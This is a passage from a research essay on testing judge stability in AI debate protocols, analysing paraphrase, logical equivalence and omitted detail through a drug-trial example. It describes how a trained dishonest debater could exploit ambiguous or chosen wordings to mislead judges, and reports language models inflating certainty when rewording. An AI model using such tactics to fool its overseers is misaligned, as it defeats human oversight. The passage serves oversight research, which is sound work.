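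For the same reason, log-odds can't replace ε in the definition of stability. The definition measures error from the correct answers, 0 and 1, where log-odds are infinite, so any judge with any doubt would have an infinite error. Prover-estimator debate also bases its rewards on differences in probability. The effect of a given difference on the conclusion depends on the decomposition. Under the two-out-of-three rule with unrelated failures, raising all three subclaims from 0.50 to 0.55 adds about 0.07 to the probability of the drug claim, while raising them from 0.94 to 0.99 adds only 0.01. If a claim needs ten subclaims to be true together, the first change adds less than 0.002 and the second adds 0.37.

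An experiment on judges should probably report the change in both probability and log-odds. The change in probability is the one to compare with ε. The change in log-odds better indicates whether an edit has added or removed evidence, especially when judges were already confident.

### When a debater chooses the words

Testing random paraphrases shows how judges react to ordinary rewording, but a debater chooses its wording to win. Suppose one wording in a thousand gets judges to accept a false subclaim. An experimenter who tests 50 random wordings has a 95% chance of finding none of these. A debater that tries 5,000 during training has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, which the reward will then reinforce. Judges can therefore do well on average over random paraphrases and still be misled by the worst ones.

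Stability doesn't protect against this, because it helps only the honest prover. The guarantee against a dishonest prover assumes that the judge answers correctly, which is false when a wording reliably fools the judge.

Ambiguity is the best-documented way for a debater to exploit wording. In their experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could win by using a phrase with two meanings and switching between them. Suppose the debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four. It supports this with two subclaims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. When asked to list them, it gives 2, 3 and 5 for the first and 5 and 7 for the second. Each answer is correct on some reading of "between", but no single reading gives five different primes. S1 has the same weakness. "Lower pressure in the treated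 group" could mean lower than before the trial or lower than among untreated patients. If everyone's pressure fell during the trial, S1 is true in the first sense but may be false in the second, which is the sense the argument depends on.

Such a sentence may have no neutral paraphrase. Rewording it as "lower than in the untreated group" selects one of its meanings, so a judge who changes her verdict may be right to do so.

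Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge any answer that conflicts with what the opponent says now. That makes it much harder to change a definition halfway through. The UK AI Security Institute points out that more recent debates with people have not used the method, and asks researchers to find out whether its benefits hold up. The method is awkward to use with human debaters because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind. Prover-estimator debate has a partial safeguard, which is that the prover must supply the evidence for the judge in the last round without seeing the rest of the debate. The prover therefore cannot adjust the text to suit the latest challenge, but it could still choose one misleading wording in advance and use it every time.

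Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic human error as a gap in their protocol, and Irving has outlined a way to tolerate some of it. Irving assumes that the judge may be completely wrong on a small share of questions, say 1%, instead of assuming a small doubt about every answer. The proposal doesn't require anyone to know which questions the judge gets wrong.

One debater, Alice, argues for a claim, and the other, Bob, argues against it. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most 1% of questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every choice Bob could make. A single wording that fools the judge would be little use to her, because Bob could mark it.

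The full list of marked questions would be too long to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start and ask it about each question as it comes up, resetting it every time so that it can't adapt to the debate. Asking the copy about a random sample of other questions shows whether it is marking too many.

It is still unclear what the 1% is a share of. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally meet from the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Debaters might steer nearly every exchange toward strange questions that are rare among the normal ones. Similarly, a phrase that misleads judges may appear in one out of a thousand ordinary paraphrases but in half of all debates. Error rates measured on ordinary paraphrases would not predict how often judges err in such debates, and researchers can collect the debaters' own wordings only after training them.

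## Paraphrase

Most working definitions of paraphrase allow some change in content, although paraphrase looks like the smallest edit an experimenter could make to an argument because only the words should change. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen et al., 2024) lists three definitions, from strict to loose: different words with the same meaning, restatements with approximately the same meaning, and "talking about the same situation in a different way". An experimenter who asks for "paraphrases" could get any of these.

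### Three ways to define it

*A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) defines paraphrase strictly, using logic. Two sentences, translated into formulas φ₁ and φ₂, are paraphrases if each formula entails the other given B, the background knowledge that all speakers share. For example, "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "The Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" if B includes the rule that whatever someone paints is that person's work. The reverse entailment needs more background knowledge, because some works, such as symphonies, are not painted. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis concede that it may be unclear whether a given piece of knowledge belongs in B, which makes it unclear whether the sentences are paraphrases.

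Linguists usually accept approximate equivalence. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) ignore differences in connotation, the speaker's attitude and modality (words such as "might" and "must"), so they count "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses might accommodate 40 students each" as paraphrases. This definition is too loose for a test of stability, because a single probability word can shift readers' estimates substantially.

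A third definition makes paraphrase depend on context. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen, 2024) studies news interviews, where hosts often repeat a guest's point in other words. One guest says his wife is "going through the same thing", and the host replies, "She's also looking for work." The two statements match only because of what was said earlier in the conversation. The definition used in the drug example also refers to competent readers and context, so what counts as a paraphrase under it depends on who the readers are and what else they have read.

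### Kinds of rewording

Bhagat and Hovy list 25 operations that produce paraphrases, in their broad sense of the word. To see how reliably each one works, they collected ten sentence pairs per operation and asked two people whether the sentences in each pair were paraphrases. The table gives their examples for seven operations, with the share of the ten pairs that each person accepted, averaged over the two people.

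| Operation | Example | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Google bought YouTube. / Google acquired YouTube. | 95% |
| Syntax (change of voice) | Pat loves Chris. / Chris is loved by Pat. | 85% |
| Change of perspective | Google bought YouTube. / YouTube was sold to Google. | 75% |
| World knowledge | The government declared victory in Iraq. / Bush declared victory in Iraq. | 95% |
| Approximate number | Disneyland is 32 miles from here. / Disneyland is around 30 minutes from here. | 95% |
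| Modality | Google must buy YouTube. / Google bought YouTube. | 80% |
| Implication | Google is in talks to buy YouTube. / Google bought YouTube. | 70% |

With 20 answers per row, a ten-point gap is only two answers. The world-knowledge row is also not a fair test, because Bhagat and Hovy took those pairs from collections of existing paraphrases. Even so, acceptance is clearly not a reliable sign that two sentences have the same content. The two readers accepted altered numbers more often than a switch from active to passive, and they usually accepted an expected event as a paraphrase of a completed one. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) likewise includes "bought" and "intends to buy" in a list of 24 paraphrase types, even though a debate about a merger could be entirely about whether the sale went through.

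Inferences from world knowledge are easy to mistake for rewording. In S3, the drug blocks a receptor that tightens blood vessels. An experimenter might change this to "The drug keeps blood vessels relaxed." Anyone who knows a little physiology can see the connection, but the new sentence can be false even when S3 is true, because the vessels might also tighten through another receptor.

### What readers accept as the same

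Kovatchev (2022), in *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level*, reports a direct test of whether accepted paraphrases have the same content. Kovatchev, Darina Gold and Torsten Zesch began with 13 sentences about education, technology and language. For each one, 15 people each wrote two sentences that would be true if the original were true and two that would be false, which produced 780 sentences. The researchers paired these, mostly with others from the same original, and selected 520 pairs.

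Ten crowdworkers then judged each pair on each relation. The researchers set a separate task for each relation so that workers wouldn't learn to infer one answer from another. For paraphrase, workers judged whether the two sentences had approximately the same meaning. For entailment, they judged whether the first sentence made the second true, and then whether the second made the first true. A relation counted as present if at least six of the ten judged that it held.

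By this standard, 160 pairs were paraphrases. In 64% of them, each sentence entailed the other. In 28%, only one sentence entailed the other, and in 8% neither did. Readers didn't require two-way entailment for a paraphrase, but it was nearly always enough, since 94% of the pairs that had it counted as paraphrases.

One pair from the 8% was "All around the world, girls have higher chance of getting a good school education" and "Girls get a good school education everywhere." Eight of the ten workers called these paraphrases, and the average similarity rating was 4.7 out of 5. But a higher chance of a good education doesn't guarantee one, and girls could all be well educated without having any advantage over boys.

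The exact percentages depend on the method. A pair with six votes for entailment in one direction and five in the other counts as one-way, although the two directions differ by a single vote. The two writers in a pair were also each responding to the original, and neither was trying to preserve the other's meaning. Someone carefully paraphrasing a sentence would probably preserve its meaning better.

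Still, the finding is a problem for any experiment that assumes paraphrases have the same content. If two sentences strictly entail each other, a consistent judge must give them the same probability. If the first entails the second but not the reverse, the second must be at least as probable, and the gap is the chance that the second is true and the first false. If neither entails the other, either may be more probable. In a set of edits like Kovatchev's, more than a third of the accepted paraphrases would give a judge some reason to change her probability, and she would look fragile for responding correctly. Conversely, a judge who gave both sentences about girls the same probability would look stable, although she had overlooked a real difference.

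An experimenter can reduce both errors by asking raters the two entailment questions as well as the paraphrase question, then analyzing the pairs in which each text entails the other separately from the rest. Software can also estimate entailment.

### A worked example

An experimenter might change S1 from "A trial of 400 patients found lower pressure in the treated group" to "A trial of 400 patients found that pressure fell more in the treated group." Many readers would accept this as a paraphrase. But if "lower" means lower than in the untreated group at the end of the trial, whether the two versions agree depends on the groups' starting pressures.

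| Treated group | Untreated group | Lower in treated group? | Fell more in treated group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 → 140 | 150 → 148 | Yes | Yes |
| 140 → 138 | 150 → 144 | Yes | No |
| 150 → 142 | 140 → 139 | No | Yes |

Neither version entails the other. If the groups started level, though, both versions must be true or both false.

Say a judge is 95% sure that the treated group ended lower. To judge the new wording, she also needs a view about where the groups started. If they started at the same level, she gives the new wording a probability of 0.95. If they didn't, she gives it 0.5, because the lower final reading might just reflect a lower start. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that they started at the same level, her probability for S1 becomes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, while her probabilities for S2 and S3 don't change. If both versions of S1 are true and ε is 0.1, her original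 probability of 0.95 was within ε of the correct answer of 1, but 0.86 is not.

The same edit can be much smaller or larger for another judge. A pharmacologist who knows that the trial assigned patients at random might put the chance of a level start at 98%, and her probability for S1 would fall by less than 0.01. If a reader puts that chance at only 50%, his probability for S1 would fall from 0.95 to about 0.73. If he also gives S2 and S3 a probability of 0.9 each and treats all three as independent, his probability for the drug claim drops from about 0.98 to 0.94 under the two-out-of-three rule.

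A real judge who weighs the evidence instead of applying the rule might become more confident in the drug even as she becomes less confident in S1. When the groups start at different levels, a larger fall is better evidence for the drug than a lower final reading. The edited S1 may therefore be less likely to be true but stronger evidence for the drug if it is true.

### What language models change without being asked

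Writing hundreds of paraphrases by hand is slow, so experimenters often use a language model, but models tend to change how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. Another model compared each paraphrase with its source, both unlabeled, and judged which stated the finding with more certainty. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed from the source in certainty. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had suggested that a lung disease might explain a feature of a scan, and the paraphrase stated that it did.

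When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same level of certainty, the average share of altered paraphrases fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases were then about equally common, so an experimenter who looked only at the average change would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

These figures include even slight differences, so they don't show how many paraphrases would noticeably change a judge's opinion. People also agree only weakly about which of two texts sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues compared their machine rater with 129 people and found that it matched the group's average opinion better than a typical member did. Switching to a larger model from the same company did not consistently reduce the changes.

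The wording of the request also matters. *Paper Pilot* (2026) reports a small preliminary test in which two models were asked to make carefully hedged, invented paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal." All 45 revisions added unsupported numbers, inserted promotional comparisons or removed hedges. Because the request itself encourages exaggeration, the result is weak evidence about plain paraphrasing, but it is a good reason to keep words like "polished" out of a paraphrasing prompt.

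A paraphrase can also drop a quantifier. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for claims that had lost a quantifier, moved from the past tense to the present, or turned from a description into a recommendation. Rewriting "The drug lowered pressure in 150 of 200 treated patients" as "The drug lowers blood pressure" makes the first two changes. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, three of the ten models broadened the findings in 26% to 73% of cases. Summaries have to leave things out, so paraphrases may broaden claims less often.

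Causal wording can change in the same way. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) uses a four-level scale of claim strength on which "X is associated with Y" ranks below "X might cause Y". If a model changes "Patients who took the drug had lower pressure" to "The drug reduced patients' pressure", it has added a causal claim. Belem and colleagues' measure would often count this as an increase in certainty, but they do not report how often it happens with causal verbs.

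A model can also damage the structure of an argument. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, sometimes with instructions to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote instead that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but dropped the "perhaps", so the stated reason now counts against the conclusion. The models had received an expert's comments on each draft, which may have encouraged substantive changes.

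Numbers are the easiest of these to protect. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) covers 91,953 rewritten abstracts from 23 model versions. For every version, at least half of the rewrites kept all the original numerals, but nearly half could have lost one. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), the researchers told the paraphrasing model to keep every number and reran it until the numbers in both versions matched. Such a check would catch a change from "400 patients" to "hundreds of patients", but not a swap of the results for the treated and untreated groups.

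### Who is reading, and what they have read

Checking paraphrases by hand does not fully solve the problem, because people disagree about them too. Wegmann and colleagues gave their annotators 15 minutes of training and then showed them an exchange in which a guest says, "Maybe the money will help," and the host answers, "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." Nine out of 20 called the answer a paraphrase. Both judgments are defensible, since the host could be agreeing or politely doubting that the money will do any good. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) similarly reports that human annotators often disagreed about whether machine rewrites of scientific claims preserved the meaning.

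Some of this disagreement comes from differences in background knowledge. In the logical definition, B is the background knowledge all speakers share, but a pharmacologist knows much more than that. To her, "an antihypertensive" and "a drug that lowers blood pressure" are interchangeable, while a lay judge may not know the first term.

Experts can also distinguish between wordings that a lay reader would treat as the same. The earlier paraphrase of S1 replaced "the treated group" with "the people who got the drug". Statisticians usually include everyone assigned to the drug in the treated group, even those who never took it or soon stopped, and according to S2 some patients did stop. To a statistician, the two phrases can therefore refer to different people. Experts and lay readers may differ just as much over causal wording. According to earlier research cited in *Causal Language in Observational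 Studies* (2025), general readers often struggle to distinguish a claim that one thing may cause another from a claim that the two are correlated. Changing "is associated with" to "may cause" could barely change a lay judge's probability but clearly lower a specialist's.

The edits that count as small for specialists can differ from those that count as small for lay judges, and neither set has to contain the other. An edit that three pharmacologists approve may still be large for a lay judge.

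Whether two versions are paraphrases depends as much on what the judge has already read as on what she knows. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", which are close to equivalent when the listener can tell which animal the speaker means, though someone who dislikes chihuahuas may be fond of other dogs. In the blood-pressure example, adding a sentence saying that both groups started at the same average pressure would make "lower" and "fell more" equivalent. But in a recursive debate, that sentence might be in the introduction while the judge sees only S1. The two versions would then be paraphrases for someone reading the whole argument but not for the judge. People checking the edits should therefore have about the same expertise as the judges and see exactly the same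 text.

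## Logical equivalence

An experimenter can be sure of keeping an argument's content by replacing a statement with a logically equivalent one, since logic alone guarantees that the two are true in exactly the same cases. For example, the contrapositive of S2, "Every patient whose pressure rose again had stopped taking the drug", is "No patient who kept taking the drug saw their pressure rise again." If "patients" means people who started on the drug and then either stayed on it or stopped for good, the only counterexample to either statement is a patient who kept taking the drug and whose pressure rose again. Records that contain such a patient refute both statements, and complete records without one confirm both.

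### Why the edit should have size zero

A judge whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability, must give S2 and its contrapositive the same probability. S2 cannot be true while its contrapositive is false, so that combination has probability 0, and all of S2's probability belongs to cases in which both statements are true. The same holds for the contrapositive, so the two probabilities are equal.

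A betting argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti shows how a judge who breaks this rule can lose money. Suppose she gives S2 a probability of 0.90 and the contrapositive 0.80. She should then consider it fair to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if S2 is true, and to sell for 80 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the contrapositive is true. If she makes both trades, she loses 10 cents whether the statements are true or false. If they are true, she collects a dollar on the first ticket and owes a dollar on the second. If they are false, neither ticket pays.

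On this view the edit has size zero, in both probability and log-odds, and a judge who changes her verdict has made a mistake. Logical equivalence is also a clearer standard than paraphrase because people seldom disagree about whether two statements meet it, as Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Psychologists call the same idea description invariance when they apply it to decisions: equivalent descriptions of the options should lead to the same choice. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, quote an earlier description of this principle as "normatively unassailable" but argue against it.

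### All logical truths are equivalent

The coherence argument assumes a judge who recognizes every equivalence. Such a judge would already give every logical truth a probability of 1, so nobody would need a debate to convince her of a proof.

Logical truths are true in every possible case, so they are all equivalent to each other. "Either it rained or it didn't" is equivalent to a theorem of logic that takes 300 pages to prove. *Information Flow and Impossible Situations* (Sequoiah-Grayson, 2006) explains that the classical theory of semantic information gives equivalent sentences the same content and every logical truth an information measure of zero. The theory's originators allowed for a separate, psychological kind of information that logical truths could carry, but did not develop the idea.

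An experimenter who relied on equivalence alone could therefore replace the steps of a proof with completely different steps and record no change. In the earlier example of a large number, if the number is prime, each of the hundred subclaims that a certain interval contains no factor is a mathematical truth. So is every step of any other proof that the number is prime. (Strictly, these are logical truths only when they include the axioms of arithmetic as conditions.) But the interval argument has a ρ of 100, so prover-estimator debate would treat it very differently from a proof with a stable decomposition.

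Many philosophers conclude that two sentences can be true in exactly the same possible cases and still differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) defines a concept as hyperintensional if it distinguishes between contents that are necessarily equivalent. Belief seems to be hyperintensional. If a neighbor called Mike is Jack the Ripper, then on the usual view of names "Mike is Mike" and "Mike is Jack the Ripper" are true in the same possible cases, but someone can believe the first without suspecting the second. The current version of the entry also gives the example of a job applicant who hears either that she has a 40% chance of succeeding or that she has a 60% chance of failing. People are more inclined to expect success after hearing the 40% version.

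The view remains contested. The philosopher Kit Fine defended it in an Oxford debate (*Hyperintensionality*, 2026), but a critic can accept that people react differently to equivalent sentences and still hold that the sentences have the same content, presented in different ways. An experimenter doesn't have to settle this, because a difference that judges react to can affect their verdict whether or not it is part of the meaning.

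### Hempel's ravens

Equivalent statements can also seem to need different evidence. In the 1940s, the philosopher Carl Hempel considered the claim that all ravens are black, which is equivalent to the claim that everything that isn't black isn't a raven. A black raven seems to support the first claim. A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, so by the same reasoning it supports the second. But whatever supports a statement should also support its equivalents, so the white shoe should be evidence that all ravens are black, which sounds absurd.

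Hempel accepted the conclusion and thought the absurdity was an illusion. A common later answer is that the shoe supports the claim, but only very slightly, because there are far more non-black things than ravens. Looking at a random non-black object is a very inefficient way to search for a white raven.

The blood-pressure example works the same way. Say 200 patients started on the drug, 150 kept taking it, and 20 saw their pressure rise again. A judge gives a 50% probability to S2 and 50% to there being exactly one exception, a patient who stayed on the drug and relapsed anyway. If she checks one of the 20 relapsed patients at random and finds that he had stopped taking the drug, her probability for S2 rises to about 51.3%. If she checks one of the 150 who stayed on the drug and finds that his pressure is still low, it rises only to about 50.2%. These figures are the same for S2 and its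 contrapositive, so a coherent judge has no reason to prefer either wording.

But S2 draws attention to the patients who relapsed, and the contrapositive to those who kept taking the drug. In a recursive debate, a prover that starts from S2 might offer 20 subclaims, one for each relapsed patient, that the patient had stopped taking the drug. If it starts from the contrapositive, it might offer 150 subclaims, one for each patient who stayed on the drug, that the patient still has low pressure. Either list settles the question, and each requires all of its subclaims, so ρ is 20 for the first list and 150 for the second. The prover doesn't have to follow the wording, and a good one would choose the shorter list each time. Still, an edit of size zero at one level can lead to a much less stable argument at the next.

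### What a choice of words reveals

Coherence constrains one person's probabilities at one time. Most experiments on wording show each version to a different group, so the groups have different evidence about which words the speaker chose. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that this difference can matter. They call two wordings information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them.

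Their argument is a short application of Bayes' rule. Suppose a speaker is more likely to use wording A when some background fact holds than when it doesn't, and otherwise uses wording B. A listener who hears A should then give that fact a higher probability than one who hears B. This is true even if A and B are logically equivalent, because the listener learns that somebody said A as well as that A is true, and somebody having said A is not equivalent to somebody having said B.

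To test whether speakers choose their words in this way, Sher and McKenzie had people roll a six-sided die six times and describe the result. Some people had a die with one black side and five white ones, while others had a die with five black sides and one white one. The researchers had secretly weighted some of the dice so that both groups would often get similar results. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those with one black side said that the die had come up black three times out of six, compared with only 36% of those with five black sides. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than expected, which was black for the die with one black side and white for the die with five.

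A listener who knows these habits and starts out thinking the two dice are equally likely should put the chance that the die has only one black side at about 70% if she hears "black three out of six", and at about 21% if she hears "white three out of six". Both descriptions give her the same result, so her estimates differ because the choice of color is evidence about the die.

A medical report can reveal background facts in the same way. "Pressure fell in 150 of 200 treated patients" and "Pressure did not fall in 50 of 200 treated patients" describe the same outcome, but a doctor may be more likely to use the negative version if other drugs do better. A patient who hears that version and becomes less keen on the drug may be reasoning well. Two experiments in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* suggest that such inferences are enough to change people's judgments, and that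 blocking them may stop the change.

Many people defend their reactions even after they see both wordings. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once with it labeled "85% lean" and once with it labeled "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. The researchers then showed them both versions side by side and explained that only the description had changed, but just 15% of all participants revised their answers. After reading arguments for and against treating the descriptions alike, only 2% did. In another experiment, just over half the participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether her doctor spoke of 80% cured or 20% still sick.

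Readers can also draw such inferences when the wording is no guide to the facts. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 adults a report that girls and boys perform equally well in mathematics. Some read that girls do just as well as boys, and the others read that boys do just as well as girls. Participants then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Among the 29% who did not later cite these statements as an influence, 77% chose boys after reading "girls do just as well as boys" and 35% after reading the other version. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%. The group named second sounds like the standard of comparison, but Holmes and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the order was not evidence of who was better at mathematics. The forced choice may have made the effect look larger, because participants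 could not answer that the groups were equal.

A debater, unlike a doctor, has a reason to pick whichever wording helps it win. If it would say "Pressure fell in 150 of 200" whether or not other drugs do better, a judge can learn nothing about those drugs from its choice of words, and a judge who understands this should ignore that choice. People seem to adjust this way. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) put 146 students into pairs. One student chose a description, and the other guessed a background fact from it. In the first 16 rounds, both scored when the guess was right, and speakers chose informative wordings, which listeners used. In the next 16, the speaker scored only when the listener guessed wrong. Speakers' choices then no longer depended on the background fact, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different wordings.

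*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people. Making the speaker a competitor also consistently weakened framing effects, but making the speaker seem less free to choose the words weakened them only occasionally.

An honest debater differs somewhat from the competing speakers in these studies because she wants the judge to get the right answer. But the judge doesn't know which debater is honest, and both want to sound convincing, so logical equivalence is a better standard for a judge in a debate than for a patient listening to her doctor. An experimenter should tell judges who chose the words and why. Otherwise, a judge may assume that a neutral researcher wrote the text and draw inferences that would be reasonable in ordinary conversation. To test coherence, the experimenter can show the same judge both wordings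 and ask for a probability for each. Even this simple test is likely to find failures, because people often give an event a higher probability when a description spells out its parts.

### Harmless rewordings that logic rules out

Logical equivalence is also too strict, because almost every paraphrase that a careful writer would produce fails it. Logic alone fixes the meaning of only a few words, such as "not", "and", "if" and "every". It can't establish that "bought" means the same as "acquired", or that "the treated group" in S1 means the people who got the drug.

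Even the contrapositive of S2 is equivalent to S2 only under the assumption about who counts as a patient. The trial in the running example also had an untreated group. If "patients" includes them, an untreated patient whose pressure rose again makes S2 false, because she never took the drug and so had not stopped taking it, but she does not make "No patient who kept taking the drug saw their pressure rise again" false. The version in the running example's table, "If a patient had not stopped taking the drug, that patient's pressure did not rise again," avoids this problem by keeping the exact terms of S2. But it is clumsy, and a judge may change her verdict because she finds it hard to follow.

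One remedy is to allow background knowledge, as the logical definition of paraphrase does with its set B. A dictionary in B makes "bought" and "acquired" interchangeable. But adding more knowledge brings back the problem of counting different claims as equivalent. If B includes the trial results and the pharmacology of the drug, it guarantees both S1 and S3, which makes them equivalent given B. A clinical finding would then count as a rewording of a claim about receptors. An experimenter could limit B to the meanings of words, but these are often hard to separate from other knowledge. Software that estimates entailment doesn't solve this, since it usually predicts what ordinary readers would infer rather than what follows logically.

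### When two texts are the same argument

The comparisons so far are between single statements, but a debate judge evaluates an argument. Whether an edit changes the argument or only its wording depends on what an argument is.

In *Arguments as Abstract Objects*, Simard Smith and Moldovan (2011) hold that the word "argument" refers to an abstract object and not to a speech act, so two people can give the same argument on different days. They reject the view that an argument is an act of arguing, under which every new utterance is a new argument and no edit leaves the argument the same. The speech act can still matter to a judge. "The trial found lower pressure, so the drug works" commits the speaker to the trial result, but "Suppose the trial found lower pressure; then the drug works" doesn't, even though the result is the same in both.

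Even when arguments are treated as abstract objects, it is unclear where one ends and the next begins. *A Few Remarks On The Individuation Of Arguments* (1998) compares how two logic textbooks count them. Irving Copi counts one argument for each conclusion, however many premises support it. Monroe Beardsley counts a whole connected structure of reasons as one argument, even if it has many intermediate conclusions. In the earlier debate tree with 10,000 claims at the bottom, 1,111 claims have subclaims, so Copi would count 1,111 arguments and Beardsley would count one.

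The paper itself proposes to count inferences. Anselm's proof of God's existence and Aquinas's Third Way have the same conclusion, but we can't grade them properly if we treat them as one argument. If Anselm's proof fails and Aquinas's succeeds, the combined argument is not good, bad or anything in between. The paper accepts the looser ways of counting in everyday speech and introductory textbooks.

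Counting inferences fits the drug example well. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the drug claim has three arguments: one from S1 and S2, one from S1 and S3, and one from S2 and S3. If the rule requires all three subclaims, it has only one. Editing the rule therefore changes which arguments the text contains, even if every subclaim and the conclusion stay the same.

Formal logic offers a more exact test. Amgoud, Besnard and Vesic (2014), in *Equivalence in logic-based argumentation*, define an argument as a pair of a support and a conclusion. The support is a finite, consistent set of premises that entails the conclusion and contains no premise that could be dropped. They then define three ways in which two arguments can be equivalent:

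| Relation | Supports | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| ≈₁ | identical | logically equivalent |
| ≈₂ | equivalent, premise by premise | identical |
| ≈₃ | equivalent, premise by premise | logically equivalent |

The third relation includes the other two, and Amgoud and colleagues use it for most of their results. Under this relation, "if x then y" and "not x, or y" count as the same premise or conclusion, so an experimenter could replace "If this patient's pressure rose, she had stopped taking the drug" with "Either this patient's pressure did not rise or she had stopped taking the drug."

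Comparing supports premise by premise is stricter than comparing their consequences. The two premises x and y have the same consequences as the single premise "x and y", but Amgoud and colleagues treat the two supports as distinct. They also point out that any two contradictory sets of premises, such as {x, not x} and {y, not y}, have the same consequences in classical logic even if they are otherwise unrelated, because everything follows from a contradiction. Joining premises also matters for stability. If a debater joins S1 and S3 with "and", the estimator gives the joined claim a single probability, and errors of 0.1 in each subclaim can become an error of 0.2.

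Amgoud and colleagues also prove a formal version of the claim that equivalent edits should change nothing. In their systems, arguments attack one another, for instance when the conclusion of one contradicts a premise of another, and a set of rules decides which arguments to accept. If arguments with equivalent conclusions attack the same targets, and arguments with equivalent supports are open to the same attacks, then equivalent arguments always have the same status. With human judges and debaters, both conditions are in doubt, since a debater may find an objection to one wording that it would miss in the other.

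This definition still allows too much, because it compares only premises and conclusions, not the steps in between. Two different proofs of a theorem from the same axioms can therefore count as the same argument. Logical truths are an extreme case. They follow from no premises, so each has an empty support, and all arguments for logical truths are equivalent under ≈₃.

Debaters in a recursive debate argue about the missing steps, so a suitable test would apply ≈₃'s premise-by-premise comparison to the whole decomposition. At every level, each subclaim would need an equivalent partner, and the rule that combines the subclaims would have to stay the same. An experimenter who replaces S2 with its contrapositive must therefore keep the subclaims beneath it fixed. If the prover can switch from 20 relapsed patients to 150 who stayed on the drug, a different verdict could be due to the new decomposition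 rather than to the wording of S2.

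## Leaving out detail

Cutting words from an argument usually removes content, whereas a paraphrase or a logically equivalent statement is meant to keep it. For example, "A trial of 400 patients found lower pressure in the treated group" entails "A trial found lower pressure in the treated group", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, since the trial might have had only 40 patients.

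Most measures of distance ignore this difference. A count of changed words is the same whether an experimenter deletes or inserts "of 400 patients", but only the insertion can turn a true sentence into a false one. An experimenter therefore needs to record the direction of an edit as well as its size. Kovatchev and his co-workers did something similar when they labeled sentence pairs for specificity separately from entailment and similarity.

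Deleting words can also make a claim stronger. Without "whose pressure rose again", S2 becomes "Every patient had stopped taking the drug". To tell whether a deletion has added or removed information, the experimenter has to check which version entails the other, not which is shorter.

### A likelier claim can be weaker evidence

When a deletion weakens a claim, the shorter version must be at least as probable as the longer one (P(A) ≥ P(A and B)). Let A be the claim that a trial found lower pressure in the treated group, and B the claim that this trial had 400 patients. Suppose a judge is 95% sure of A and, if A is true, 97% sure of B. Her probability for S1 is 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.92. Deleting "of 400 patients" raises it to 0.95.

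But the shorter sentence is weaker evidence that the drug works. Suppose the judge initially gives the drug a 10% chance of working and thinks a useless drug would pass a trial of any size 2.5% of the time. She thinks a drug that works would pass a trial of 400 patients 90% of the time, but a trial of 20 patients only 10% of the time, because chance differences between patients can hide the effect in a small trial. If she accepts the report, a pass with 400 patients raises her estimate to 80%, and a pass with 20 patients raises it to 31%. If the text doesn't give the size, and she had thought the two sizes equally likely, her estimate rises to 69%. Deleting the size therefore makes the drug claim less probable by 0.11, even though it makes S1 more probable by 0.03.

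The two-out-of-three rule doesn't account for this loss, because it counts S1 only as true or false. If S2 and S3 each have a probability of 0.9 and all three are independent, the rule raises the probability of the drug claim from 0.976 to 0.981. A judge who follows the rule and a judge who weighs the evidence would revise the probability in opposite directions, and neither would be making a mistake. An experimenter can separate the two effects by asking for the probability of S1, and then for the probability that the drug works if S1 is true.

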